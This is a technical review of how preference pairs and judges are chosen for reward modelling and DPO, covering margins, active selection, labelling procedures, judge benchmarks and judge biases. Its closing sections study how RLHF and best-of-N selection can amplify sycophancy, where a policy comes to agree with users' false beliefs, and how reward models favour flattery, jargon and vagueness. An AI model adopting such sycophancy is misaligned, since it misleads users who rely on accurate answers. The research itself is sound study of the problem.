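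The guarantee for the reward model's accuracy has an error term proportional to 1/(N² × connectivity). Increasing N reduces this term until connectivity falls faster than N² rises. The term also shrinks as the number of pairs grows, so wide margins help most when the dataset is small.

This trade-off was clear in synthetic data. Larger values of N gave better accuracy with few pairs, but N = 2 did at least as well from 8,192 pairs onwards and beat N = 8 by up to 10 points at 131,072 pairs. The researchers then used UltraFeedback prompts, completions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model as the judge. Larger N again helped with few pairs, but with many pairs N = 2 only caught up. The researchers suggest that the missing comparisons mattered less here because the test pairs did not cover the whole quality range evenly. So far, a large N has harmed reward modelling only in the synthetic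 data.

### Scarce labels and scarce generation

Pukdee and colleagues advise a large N when labels are scarce, because the model then learns more from each pair. When labels are cheap and generation is the main cost, they advise a small N and more pairs. On the UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The N = 16 dataset had a quarter as many pairs but needed twice as many completions (32,768 against 16,384).

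The advice on scarce labels depends on what counts as a label. The paper gives about log₂N as the number of pairwise comparisons needed to find the best of N, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. A judge who sees two completions at a time would therefore need 30,720 comparisons to produce the 2,048 pairs with N = 16, nearly four times the 8,192 needed for the ordinary pairs. A large N saves labelling effort if a person can pick the best of several at a glance, as with images, but the saving may disappear for long texts.

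The theory also assumes that the judge never makes mistakes or finds two completions equal. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the same reward model labelled the training and test pairs, so its judgements were correct by definition, but human labellers are much less consistent.

An imperfect judge's labels are more reliable when the score gap is wide, which favours a large N. But the completion it scores highest is likely to be one it has overrated. If the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow bell curves, half of the top score's lead over the average score is error, whatever the value of N.

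Increasing N widens the margin between every pair of completions, but changing the generator can target particular pairs, because the margin between two completions also depends on how much of the generator's output falls between them. Generating many mediocre answers should therefore help a reward model separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4, pairing the best completion with a random one. On safety prompts, adding low-scoring completions improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it, as predicted. The results on general prompts fit the theory less well. Spreading completions across the middle and upper range of scores should help, but accuracy rose when the researchers reduced the share of completions in that range. They think the completions were too concentrated there to begin with.

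### Best against worst with an imperfect judge

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tested pairing the best completion with the worst when the judge choosing them makes mistakes. They trained a judge on half of a set of human labels, then had a policy write 64 completions to each of the remaining prompts at a temperature of 0.7. The judge picked the best and worst through a knockout tournament. They then trained a new reward model on equal amounts of human-labelled and judge-labelled pairs.

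The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts. The last column shows how often a summary the reward model picked from 64 candidates beat one from the starting policy, according to a separate model trained on other human labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
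| The same, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Adding random pairs slightly hurt the results because the judge had to label pairs of similar quality, and its mistakes ended up in the preference data. Pairing the best completion with the worst avoided most of these pairs. In experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, where the judge was always right, pairing the best with the worst beat pairing the best with a random completion only on small datasets. The larger difference here probably comes from label errors.

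The judge itself agreed with 72.5% of the human labels. It compared two summaries directly, which tends to be more accurate than scoring them separately. Part of the gain may therefore come from using a more accurate judge's labels to train a reward model that scores one completion at a time.

Pace and colleagues also prove that the labels become reliable as N grows. If the judge's preference probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, then for very large N the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% when ε = 0.1. The proof needs two strong assumptions, that ε holds for every possible completion and that some pair exists on which the true preference is certain. Sampling many completions and keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring ones tends to select those on which the judge is most wrong. The researchers recognised this risk but saw no sign of it up to N = 64.

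Discarding the pairs about which the judge was least confident improved the results further. With human labels, Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering by confidence made the reward model worse. One possible reason for the difference is that discarded synthetic pairs are easy to replace by generating more. Another is that a person's label for a close pair still contains information about human preferences, while a model's may contain little more than its own error.

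### How low the rejected completion should be

When DPO trains on the best and worst completions for each prompt, sampling more completions stops improving the policy at a fairly modest number. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Mistral models on completions to UltraFeedback prompts. They sampled the completions from each model at a temperature of 0.8 and scored them with the ArmoRM reward model. Going from two completions per prompt to five raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.9% to 45.2%. The win rate was 46.9% with 20 completions, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

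To find out which end of the range caused the decline, the researchers drew 200 completions per prompt and selected seven by score: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to the mean (μ) and to one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side of it. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairs, producing 84 policies. The best results usually came from pairing a chosen completion at μ + 2σ or the maximum with a rejected one at μ − 2σ.

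They repeated 11 of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 completions per prompt. The table gives the length-corrected win rates.

| Rejected completion | Chosen: highest | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

A win rate near 50% has a standard error of almost two points on this benchmark, so the table can't distinguish μ − 2σ from μ − σ, or perhaps even from μ. It does show that the lowest-scoring completion is a poor choice for the rejected one, and that the chosen and rejected completions shouldn't both score near the top.

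Xiao and colleagues turned this into a simple rule that takes the lowest-scoring of five random completions as rejected and the highest-scoring of all N as chosen. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, though for a normal distribution it averages only 1.16σ below the mean. The rule still works, which is consistent with the flat stretch in the table. Performance rose for all four models as N increased from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

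The extra sampling brings a fairly small improvement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% with 400 completions and a rejected one at μ − 2σ, compared with 45.2% when the best of five completions was paired with the worst. Another team reported 48.2% for the same model with five completions. A builder would have to generate 80 times as much text for a gain of one to four points.

The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of n scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), and they argue that a large gap flattens the DPO loss and leaves little to learn. But the DPO loss contains the policy's own margin, which starts at zero for every pair, and not the judge's score gap. ArmoRM's score gaps are also far too small to flatten a sigmoid, with about 0.015 between the best and worst of five in the InCo-DPO experiments.

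The training curves support a weaker version of the explanation. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring completions gave the lowest training loss, so the policy learned to separate them easily without becoming much better at answering. The lowest-scoring of 400 completions may have failed in an unusual way that the policy would rarely produce anyway.

### Thirty generators and nine selection rules

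*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared rules for selecting pairs of completions, for both DPO and reward modelling. The researchers collected completions to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A language model rated the completions on much the same aspects as in the original UltraFeedback. The researchers used each rule to pick one pair per prompt, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the resulting dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model.

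Five of the rules are active. They use an ensemble of small networks to predict each completion's score before the judge sees it. Disagreement within the ensemble measures the uncertainty, and the networks are retrained after each batch of labels.

- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws a plausible score for each completion and takes the highest, then repeats the draw to find a second completion.
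- MaxMinLCB picks the completion that does best under pessimistic assumptions and pairs it with its strongest rival.
- Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) works like DTS, but takes the highest score from one draw and the lowest from the other.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap under optimistic assumptions, comparing the upper estimate for one completion with the lower estimate for the other.

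The table gives the change from the starting model. The DPO column is an average over four benchmarks, covering school maths, instruction following, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the best of several completions. The starting scores were 0.506 for DPO and 0.290 for RewardBench 2. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for DPO and 0.02 for RewardBench 2 as noise.

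| Rule | Completions judged per prompt | DPO | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four against random | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best against worst of 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
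| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For DPO, the four rules designed to pick two completions with a large quality gap did far better than the others. DTS and MaxMinLCB, which come from research on finding the best option with few trials, found good completions but often paired two good ones. DPO worked less well with those pairs than with random pairs.

Pairing the best completion with the worst worked well here with 30 candidates, although Xiao and colleagues saw its performance decline at 60. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 30 is on average about 2σ below the mean, which is close to the point they recommend. The candidates here also came from different models, so the worst was often a weak model's ordinary answer and less likely to be a strong model's rare failure.

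DRTS and DeltaUCB reached similar results while judging two completions per prompt instead of 30. They also produced better DPO policies with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the original UltraFeedback dataset. These figures count only labels. The method still has to generate 30 completions per prompt, some from very large models, before choosing two. Melikidze and colleagues recommend it where annotation is the main cost.

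### Why the fixed Qwen pair fails for reward models

The fixed pair of Qwen models gave the best DPO average in the table (+0.137) and by far the worst reward model (+0.100, against +0.278 for random pairs). Much of its DPO lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, where it gained 0.316 against 0.259 for DRTS. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS gained slightly more (0.083 against 0.077). But the fixed pair beat random pairs on all four, so its success with DPO isn't due to just one benchmark.

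Melikidze and colleagues blame the lack of variety, since every training pair matches an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from Qwen3 0.6B. The theory of connectivity helps to explain why this hurts a reward model so much more. No pair contains two good answers, two poor ones, or an answer from a third model. A reward model can therefore fit the data by learning to recognise features typical of the larger model's answers, which is of little use for ranking answers from many other models.

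DPO has looser data requirements because the policy needs only a useful direction in which to change and never has to rank other models' answers. The contrast between the two models can supply that direction.

This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it, for example by removing differences in style between the two Qwen models. Two other results suggest that the fixed pair suits DPO in particular. Its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers trained policies with IPO and SimPO, which use other loss functions on the same kind of pairs. Random pairs did much better with those methods than with DPO, but only when the dataset was large. A varied pool is therefore the better choice for a builder who wants one dataset for both a reward model and a policy, even if the fixed pair does best in a DPO trial.

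### The case for close comparisons

Other researchers recommend comparing completions that are hard to tell apart. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labelling the pairs whose order is still in doubt. For each pair, they take the reward model's estimated margin m and its error bar D, and compute

remaining uncertainty = D − |m|

A pair with a margin of 3 and an error bar of 2 scores −1. Its margin is imprecise, but the order of the two completions is already clear. A pair with a margin of 0.2 and an error bar of 1 scores 0.8, so it should go to the judge first. Ranking by error bar alone would put the first pair ahead.

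In theory, the new rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a true margin of 1 and one with a true margin of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on error bars alone needs about 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels to get every order right, while the new rule needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. But the goal of getting every order right gives a near-tie as much weight as an obvious difference. A policy loses little if its reward model ranks two almost equally good answers in the wrong order. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of a reward model affects the policy.

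Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, apply a similar idea to pairs that already have labels. They compute each pair's margin from the implicit rewards of an existing DPO-trained model and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. The slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows, which supports this choice.

On four datasets, reward models trained on these subsets scored 1.3 to 4.0 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on a random 10%. On one of the four, they also beat the model trained on the full dataset. For DPO, the advantage over a random 10% was about one point on AlpacaEval 2 each time. That is within the error of a single comparison, but all four differences went the same way. Random subsets already performed close to the full datasets and beat one of them, so most of the saving came simply from using less data.

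The method keeps the pairs with the lowest margins, including negative ones, so it starts with pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the label. A model can learn most from these pairs if the judge is accurate, but many of them will be mislabelled if the judge is inaccurate.

These results don't necessarily contradict the ones favouring large gaps. Qi and colleagues decide which prompts to keep after the two completions are fixed, whereas Melikidze and colleagues keep every prompt and choose among the 435 pairs that 30 completions allow. A builder could pick two clearly different completions for each prompt and then keep the pairs that the current policy orders wrongly, though none of these studies tests that combination.

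### Active selection against random pairs

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from active selection when the policy writes its own completions during training. They compared random selection with a method from Muldrew and colleagues, using the same number of labels for each. That method first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain of its answer, then keeps the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The policies had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

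Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selecting, labelling and training took about 20 times as long. With the weakest judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons against their starting model while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Active selection did not reliably prevent this.

Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When this model trained on harmlessness prompts with random pairs, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The results varied enormously between runs because some collapsed and others did not. With active selection, the average change was less than half a point with either judge. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

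The results probably differ from those of ActiveUltraFeedback because the methods had different completions to choose from. Oh and colleagues tested a method that uses two completions per prompt from the same small policy, so it mostly decides which prompts to label. Melikidze and colleagues could pair an answer from a model with hundreds of billions of parameters with one from a model a thousand times smaller. Their results also show that active selection doesn't help by itself, since InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB all did worse than random pairs for DPO.

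Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on two sources of prompts, so their results don't rule out that another would work with on-policy data. For most builders, the cost of the judge will determine whether active selection is worthwhile. A reward model can score every completion cheaply, so active selection saves little. The case for it is strongest when experts provide the labels and the completions come from a varied pool.

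## How a judge produces labels and how judges are compared

A judge marks one of two completions as better. The label depends on both the judge and the procedure, so the same language model can label the same pair differently depending on how it is asked.

### Four labelling procedures

In the simplest procedure, a person reads both completions and picks one. A prompted language model can do the same, but its verdict may depend on which completion comes first. Builders therefore often ask it twice, with the order swapped, and keep the pair only if the same completion wins both times. NVIDIA used this method to label early versions of the preference data for Nemotron-4 340B, its 2024 model. The model's instructions for judging can come from human labelling projects. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the judges receive the human annotators' guideline and up to eight labelled pairs as examples.

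The other two procedures score each completion. In one, a language model rates each completion from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and the one with the higher average becomes the chosen completion. Tülu 3 does this with four qualities, and so do Melikidze and colleagues, whose judge reads only one completion at a time. In the other procedure, a reward model gives each completion a single score.

| Procedure | Judgements per pair | What the stored label leaves out |
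|---|---|---|
| A person picks one | 1 | Strength of preference, reasons, whether others would agree |
| A language model compares both, in both orders | 2 | All pairs with conflicting verdicts |
| A language model rates four qualities | 8 | Which quality decided the result, and by how much |
| A reward model scores each | 2 | The size of the score gap |

The number of scores or comparisons needed grows with the number of completions. With 16 completions per prompt, a reward model needs to produce 16 scores, and a judge that rates four qualities needs to produce 64. Finding the best completion by knockout takes 15 comparisons, or 30 with swapped orders, and comparing every pair once takes 120. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method and uses it to build a Chinese preference dataset, still chose comparison over separate scoring because it found comparison more precise.

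Asking the judge twice removes some random errors as well as those caused by position. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and its two verdicts are independent. Both are right for 49% of pairs and both are wrong for 9%. The builder discards the other 42%, where the verdicts disagree, and 84% of the remaining labels are correct. But if the judge misreads the same sentence both times, it gives the same wrong verdict twice and the pair stays in the dataset.

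### One pair with two different labels

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and how to reheat it. Completion A gives detailed reheating instructions but says that the rice keeps for ten days, which is dangerously long. Completion B gives a safe limit of a few days and one short sentence on reheating. A judge that reads each one separately might give these ratings:

| Quality | A | B |
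|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 5 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 5 |
| Honesty | 4 | 5 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4.25 | 4.00 |

Averaging makes A the chosen completion. If the same model compared the two directly, it could detect that they disagree about the ten days, determine which is right and pick B whichever is shown first.

The unweighted average gives a point for detail the same weight as a point for truthfulness. If truthfulness counted double, A would average 4.0 and B 4.2, and the label would change from A to B. A builder who uses an unweighted average is therefore deciding how much factual errors matter, perhaps without meaning to.

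### Ties, score gaps and soft labels

Whole-number ratings often produce ties. Melikidze and colleagues reduced them by averaging the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, two completions that would both have received a 4 under whole-number scoring can get different scores. A completion scores 4.4 if the judge puts 60% on 4 and 40% on 5, and 3.9 if it puts 90% on 4 and 10% on 3.

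One test compared whole-number and probability-based scoring on 60,829 pairs, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge. Whole-number scoring tied on 14.7% of pairs and gave the preferred completion the higher score on 75.4%. Probability-based scoring had no ties and gave the preferred completion the higher score on 76.7%. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it usually put all its probability on one digit, and ties returned.

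The researchers count this as an improvement, but the same figures can also support whole-number scoring. If whole-number scoring was right on 75.4% of pairs and tied on 14.7%, it was wrong on only about 10%, compared with 23% for the version without ties. Deciding each tie by coin toss would have raised its accuracy to 82.7%. If these figures are taken at face value, a builder who can do without one pair in seven would get more accurate labels by using whole numbers and discarding the ties. The probabilities did better in the researchers' other tests, including RewardBench 2, where they scored 0.744 against 0.698 for taking the most probable digit.

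Requiring a minimum score gap also discards near-ties. In the rice example, a required gap of 0.5 would remove the pair. Such a threshold removes many doubtful labels, but also the close comparisons that teach a reward model to rank two good answers.

A builder can instead keep close pairs and record the doubt. A hard label says only that A won. A soft label gives a probability, such as 0.7 if seven of ten judges chose A. With a soft label p and margin m = r(A) − r(B), the reward-model loss becomes

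loss = −p log sigmoid(m) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−m)

This loss is lowest at m = log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0.85 for p = 0.7. A hard label sets p to 1, so the loss has no minimum. The sigmoid of a reward model's score gap can also serve as p, but only if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that A is preferred in 70% of pairs labelled 0.7.

### Agreement and consistency

The most common test of a judge is how often its labels match people's. The highest score a judge can expect is well below 100%, because people disagree with one another. Suppose every pair has one right label and each person finds it independently with probability h. Two people then agree with probability

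h² + (1 − h)²

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on 72% of comparisons, which gives h of about 0.83. A perfect judge would therefore match any one labeller only about 83% of the time, and a judge that matched a labeller 72% of the time would be about as accurate as another labeller.

Consistency is easier to measure because it needs no human labels. The builder repeats the question, or swaps the order of the completions, and counts how often the verdict stays the same. This test can expose a bad judge but can't show that a judge is good, because a judge that always picks the longer completion would be perfectly consistent.

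Agreement has a similar weakness, because it counts errors without showing where they fall. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of pairs. If one judge's errors are random, a reward model with enough data still learns the right order, with a reward margin of about log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. If the other's errors all fall on pairs where the correct answer is cautiously worded, the reward model learns to score cautious answers lower, and more data reinforces that bias.

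### What benchmarks measure

Benchmarks test judges on pairs or groups of responses whose right answer is better established than one person's preference. RewardBench, the best-known early benchmark, is now too easy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports top scores above 95% on it, and also notes that GPT-4 set some of the "correct" labels in RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements.

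Results on Chat-Hard influenced NVIDIA's choice of judge for Nemotron-4. On these pairs, which are hard to tell apart, NVIDIA's reward model was right 87% of the time and the language-model judge 54%, barely better than guessing. NVIDIA switched to the reward model for later versions of its data. Language-model judges have since come closer to the reward model's score. In Yu, Sun and colleagues' *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), GPT-4o scores 76% on Chat-Hard, and RISE-Judge, a 32-billion-parameter language model that the researchers trained to judge, scores 83%.

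*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, in six categories that include factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the judge must find the one good completion among four, so guessing scores 25%. Program checks, agreement between two language models, or manual review determine which completion is good, depending on the category.

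The Ties category differs in that its prompts have several correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and a judge should score all of them above any wrong answer. The gap between correct and wrong answers should also be larger than the gap between two correct ones, such as red and green. A reward model that scored red much higher than the other colors would train a policy to favor red for no good reason.

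Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 completions to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

Benchmark scores predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which started at an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about as good as the same model trained with DPO (60.3). Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different model family than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training.

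Accuracy on a benchmark applies only to the completions tested. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model in RLHF scores the current policy's own outputs, which may be quite unlike the benchmark's. A judge that labels a dataset has the same problem, since the models that generated the dataset's completions may make mistakes that the benchmark never included. Malik and colleagues' tests also did not involve labelling a dataset with each judge and training on the result.

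### Changing only the judge

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Tülu 3* with five language-model judges. Each judge rated the same completions to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers trained a DPO policy on each set of labels. The policies' averages over 12 benchmarks ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. For comparison, changing the random seed in an earlier stage of training moved the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 0.3 points. The team chose GPT-4o partly for its convenience, price and speed.

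All five judges were capable general chat models answering the same questions about the same four qualities, so this result is weak evidence about other kinds of judge. Melikidze and colleagues compared their Qwen3 judge with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. It scored 0.839 against the Qwen judge's 0.744, and its lead was very large on precise instructions (0.656 against 0.369). But in early experiments, policies trained on the reward model's labels were markedly worse, so the researchers kept the Qwen judge.

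They don't explain the drop. It may occur because some of their selection rules pick the highest-scoring of 30 completions, which favours any that the judge overrates, while RewardBench 2 usually has only four to choose from.

However, language-model judges are not always better labellers than reward models. Pan and colleagues found 10,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 version of UltraFeedback where a reward model and a language-model judge ranked the completions differently. DPO training produced a better policy with the data selected by the reward model.

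Yu and colleagues compared RISE-Judge with GPT-4o as labellers of DPO data for an internal policy. The policy generated 16 completions per prompt, and each judge picked the two best and two worst through a knockout. On AlignBench, a Chinese chat benchmark scored out of 10, the policy's score rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o's labels and to 7.60 with RISE-Judge's. RISE-Judge also scored higher on RewardBench (92.7%, against 86.7% for GPT-4o). GPT-4o graded the final answers, so any bias towards its own labels should have worked against RISE-Judge.

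The overall lead may be smaller than 0.20. The paper divides AlignBench into language and reasoning, and RISE-Judge's labels led by 0.02 on language and 0.11 on reasoning. All three overall averages are lower than both of their parts, which is impossible for an ordinary average, so averaging the two parts doesn't explain the 0.20 difference.

The clearest case of a judge's benchmark accuracy predicting the quality of its labels comes from mathematics. In *Libra* (2025), seven judges marked four solutions to each problem as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Each DPO pair combined a solution marked right with one marked wrong. Policies trained on labels from judges that were more accurate on a benchmark of similar problems tended to score higher on AIME, a mathematics competition. Labels from the most accurate judge, which the researchers had trained themselves, raised a 7-billion-parameter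 policy's score on the 2025 problems from 39.2% to 43.3%.

That benchmark tests almost exactly the skill that labelling requires. A general benchmark would have been a poor guide, since Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.3% on RewardBench but only 55.1% on the mathematics, where guessing gives 50%.

The quality of preference pairs depends on which kinds of errors a judge makes, as well as its overall accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 judged 79% of the benchmark's solutions correctly, but it accepted 33% of the wrong ones and rejected only 9% of the right ones. If half the solutions were right, 27% of the chosen completions would be wrong, while 12% of the rejected ones would be right. Changing the judge also changes the amount of data, because a judge that accepts or rejects all four solutions to a problem produces no pair for it.

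### A weak judge's confident labels

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained very small judges, with 125 million or 500 million parameters, on 30% of a human-labelled dataset. These judges then labelled the other 70% and matched the human labels on only 63% to 69% of pairs.

The researchers tried keeping the 30% of labels with the largest score gaps. They also tried keeping every pair and multiplying its DPO loss by a confidence weight:

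weight = 2 × sigmoid(score gap) − 1

A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so the second pair counts about nine times as much. Unlike a soft label, this weighting leaves the training target as a certain win for the chosen completion.

The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the starting model's, in per cent.

| Policy and prompts | All human labels | Weak judge, top 30% | Weak judge, weighted |
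|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| OPT-1.3B, helpfulness | 70.2 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 71.9 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmlessness | 65.7 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpfulness | 58.5 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 72.7 | 71.3 | 75.2 |

Weighting beat the full set of human labels in five of six cases. The top 30% alone did clearly better only on harmlessness and did worse on the combined data.

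Each figure comes from a single run, and a jump from 58.5 to 70.8 in one row suggests that runs vary a lot. The starting models also differed. Each had first learned to imitate the completions its own labels marked as chosen, so poor labels could produce a weaker starting model that is easier to beat.

Even if the gains are real, they don't show that a tiny model judges better than people. Filtering by confidence selects pairs with an obvious difference, and DPO generally does well on those. Training on human labels for the same confident pairs would separate the effect of the judge from that of the selection.

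In a related experiment, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labels pairs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Training with DPO on these weaker labels produced worse policies than training on the original labels, but clearly better ones than training on random labels.

### Noisy people and biased models

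Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives a rule of thumb for choosing between human and model labellers. Human labels have high noise and low bias, and model labels have the reverse. Noise here means random errors, and bias means systematic ones, such as favouring a particular style.

There is good evidence that human labels are noisy. If labellers' errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard, the 72% agreement in Stiennon and colleagues' project implies that a majority vote of three labellers would match a researcher 78% of the time. The measured rate was 77%, so much of the disagreement behaved like random error. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that keeping only attentive users' labels improved DPO policies, though in some set-ups only marginally. Strong models are more consistent when they judge the same pair again, as GPT-4 was in Muldrew and colleagues'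 test.

The same test shows that low noise can't be assumed of every model, only of strong judges, since GPT-3.5 often contradicted itself. Some human disagreement isn't error, because two people who want different things from an answer can both be right. Taking a majority vote removes the minority's preference in these cases.

The claim that people have low bias is harder to support. Agreement between people can't reveal a bias they share, and human labellers in some datasets favour longer answers too. "Low bias" may also mean little more than that researchers usually treat human preference as the standard, and that standard can be wrong on factual questions.

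Collecting more labels from the same model reduces noise but not bias. *TaP* has at least five different models label each pair, which helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. Models trained on similar data, or on one another's outputs, may make many of the same mistakes.

Lambert's chapter recommends having models label most of the data and people label the hard or sensitive cases. Using the model's own confidence to choose the hard cases misses the pairs on which it is confidently wrong, and a biased judge may have many of those. Also sending people a random sample of the confident labels would help to find them.

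## Judge biases that pass into the reward model

A judge's preference for a feature such as bulleted lists can reach the policy the same way a preference for length does. The judge picks completions with lists more often than their quality deserves, so lists become more common among chosen completions than among rejected ones. The reward model then learns to score lists higher, and the policy writes more of them. The usual statistics don't show the problem, because the reward model predicts the judge's labels accurately and the policy's reward rises.

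### How a small preference grows

Suppose that when two completions are equally good but only one has a list, the judge picks the one with the list 65.5% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a list then adds log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points to the reward. If the policy starts with lists in 20% of its completions, using them every time adds log 5 = 1.6 to the KL. With β at 0.05, as in Stiennon and colleagues' project, the penalty rises by 0.08 points, while the average reward rises by 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51. The KL penalty therefore does little to stop the policy from using lists every time.

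Collecting more labels from the same judge makes the estimate of its preference more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The share of wins for lists has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 such pairs and half a point with 10,000, but both estimates centre on 65.5%, not 50%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training makes a policy agree more often with a user's false belief. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, agreement rises on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing completions than for correcting ones. Under light training, this amounts to comparing average rewards. Under heavy training, a few agreeing completions with very high scores can dominate the average and decide the result.

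The same thing happens with best-of-N. Suppose half of a model's completions correct the user and all score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of those score 0 while 10% score 3. Agreeing completions have the lower average score (0.3), and picking the best of 2 reduces agreement from 50% to 30%. Picking the best of 16 instead increases agreement to 56%, because 16 samples usually include at least one completion that scores 3. Testing only a small N would make the reward model appear to discourage sycophancy.

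The change in sycophancy is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the starting policy agrees with the user. A policy that almost always corrects the user therefore becomes only slightly more sycophantic.

Human judges, like models, can introduce this bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of human preference data in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

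### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Ordinary pairs can't isolate one feature, because an answer with more jargon may also be longer or more detailed. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two versions so that the model had rewritten both answers in each pair. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

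All four reward models had been trained on the Skywork project's collection of preference data. Across the five features, their preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for lists. The version with a list scored higher 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred that version too, so a strong preference for a feature is not always an error.

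On average, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs, so the reward models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked.

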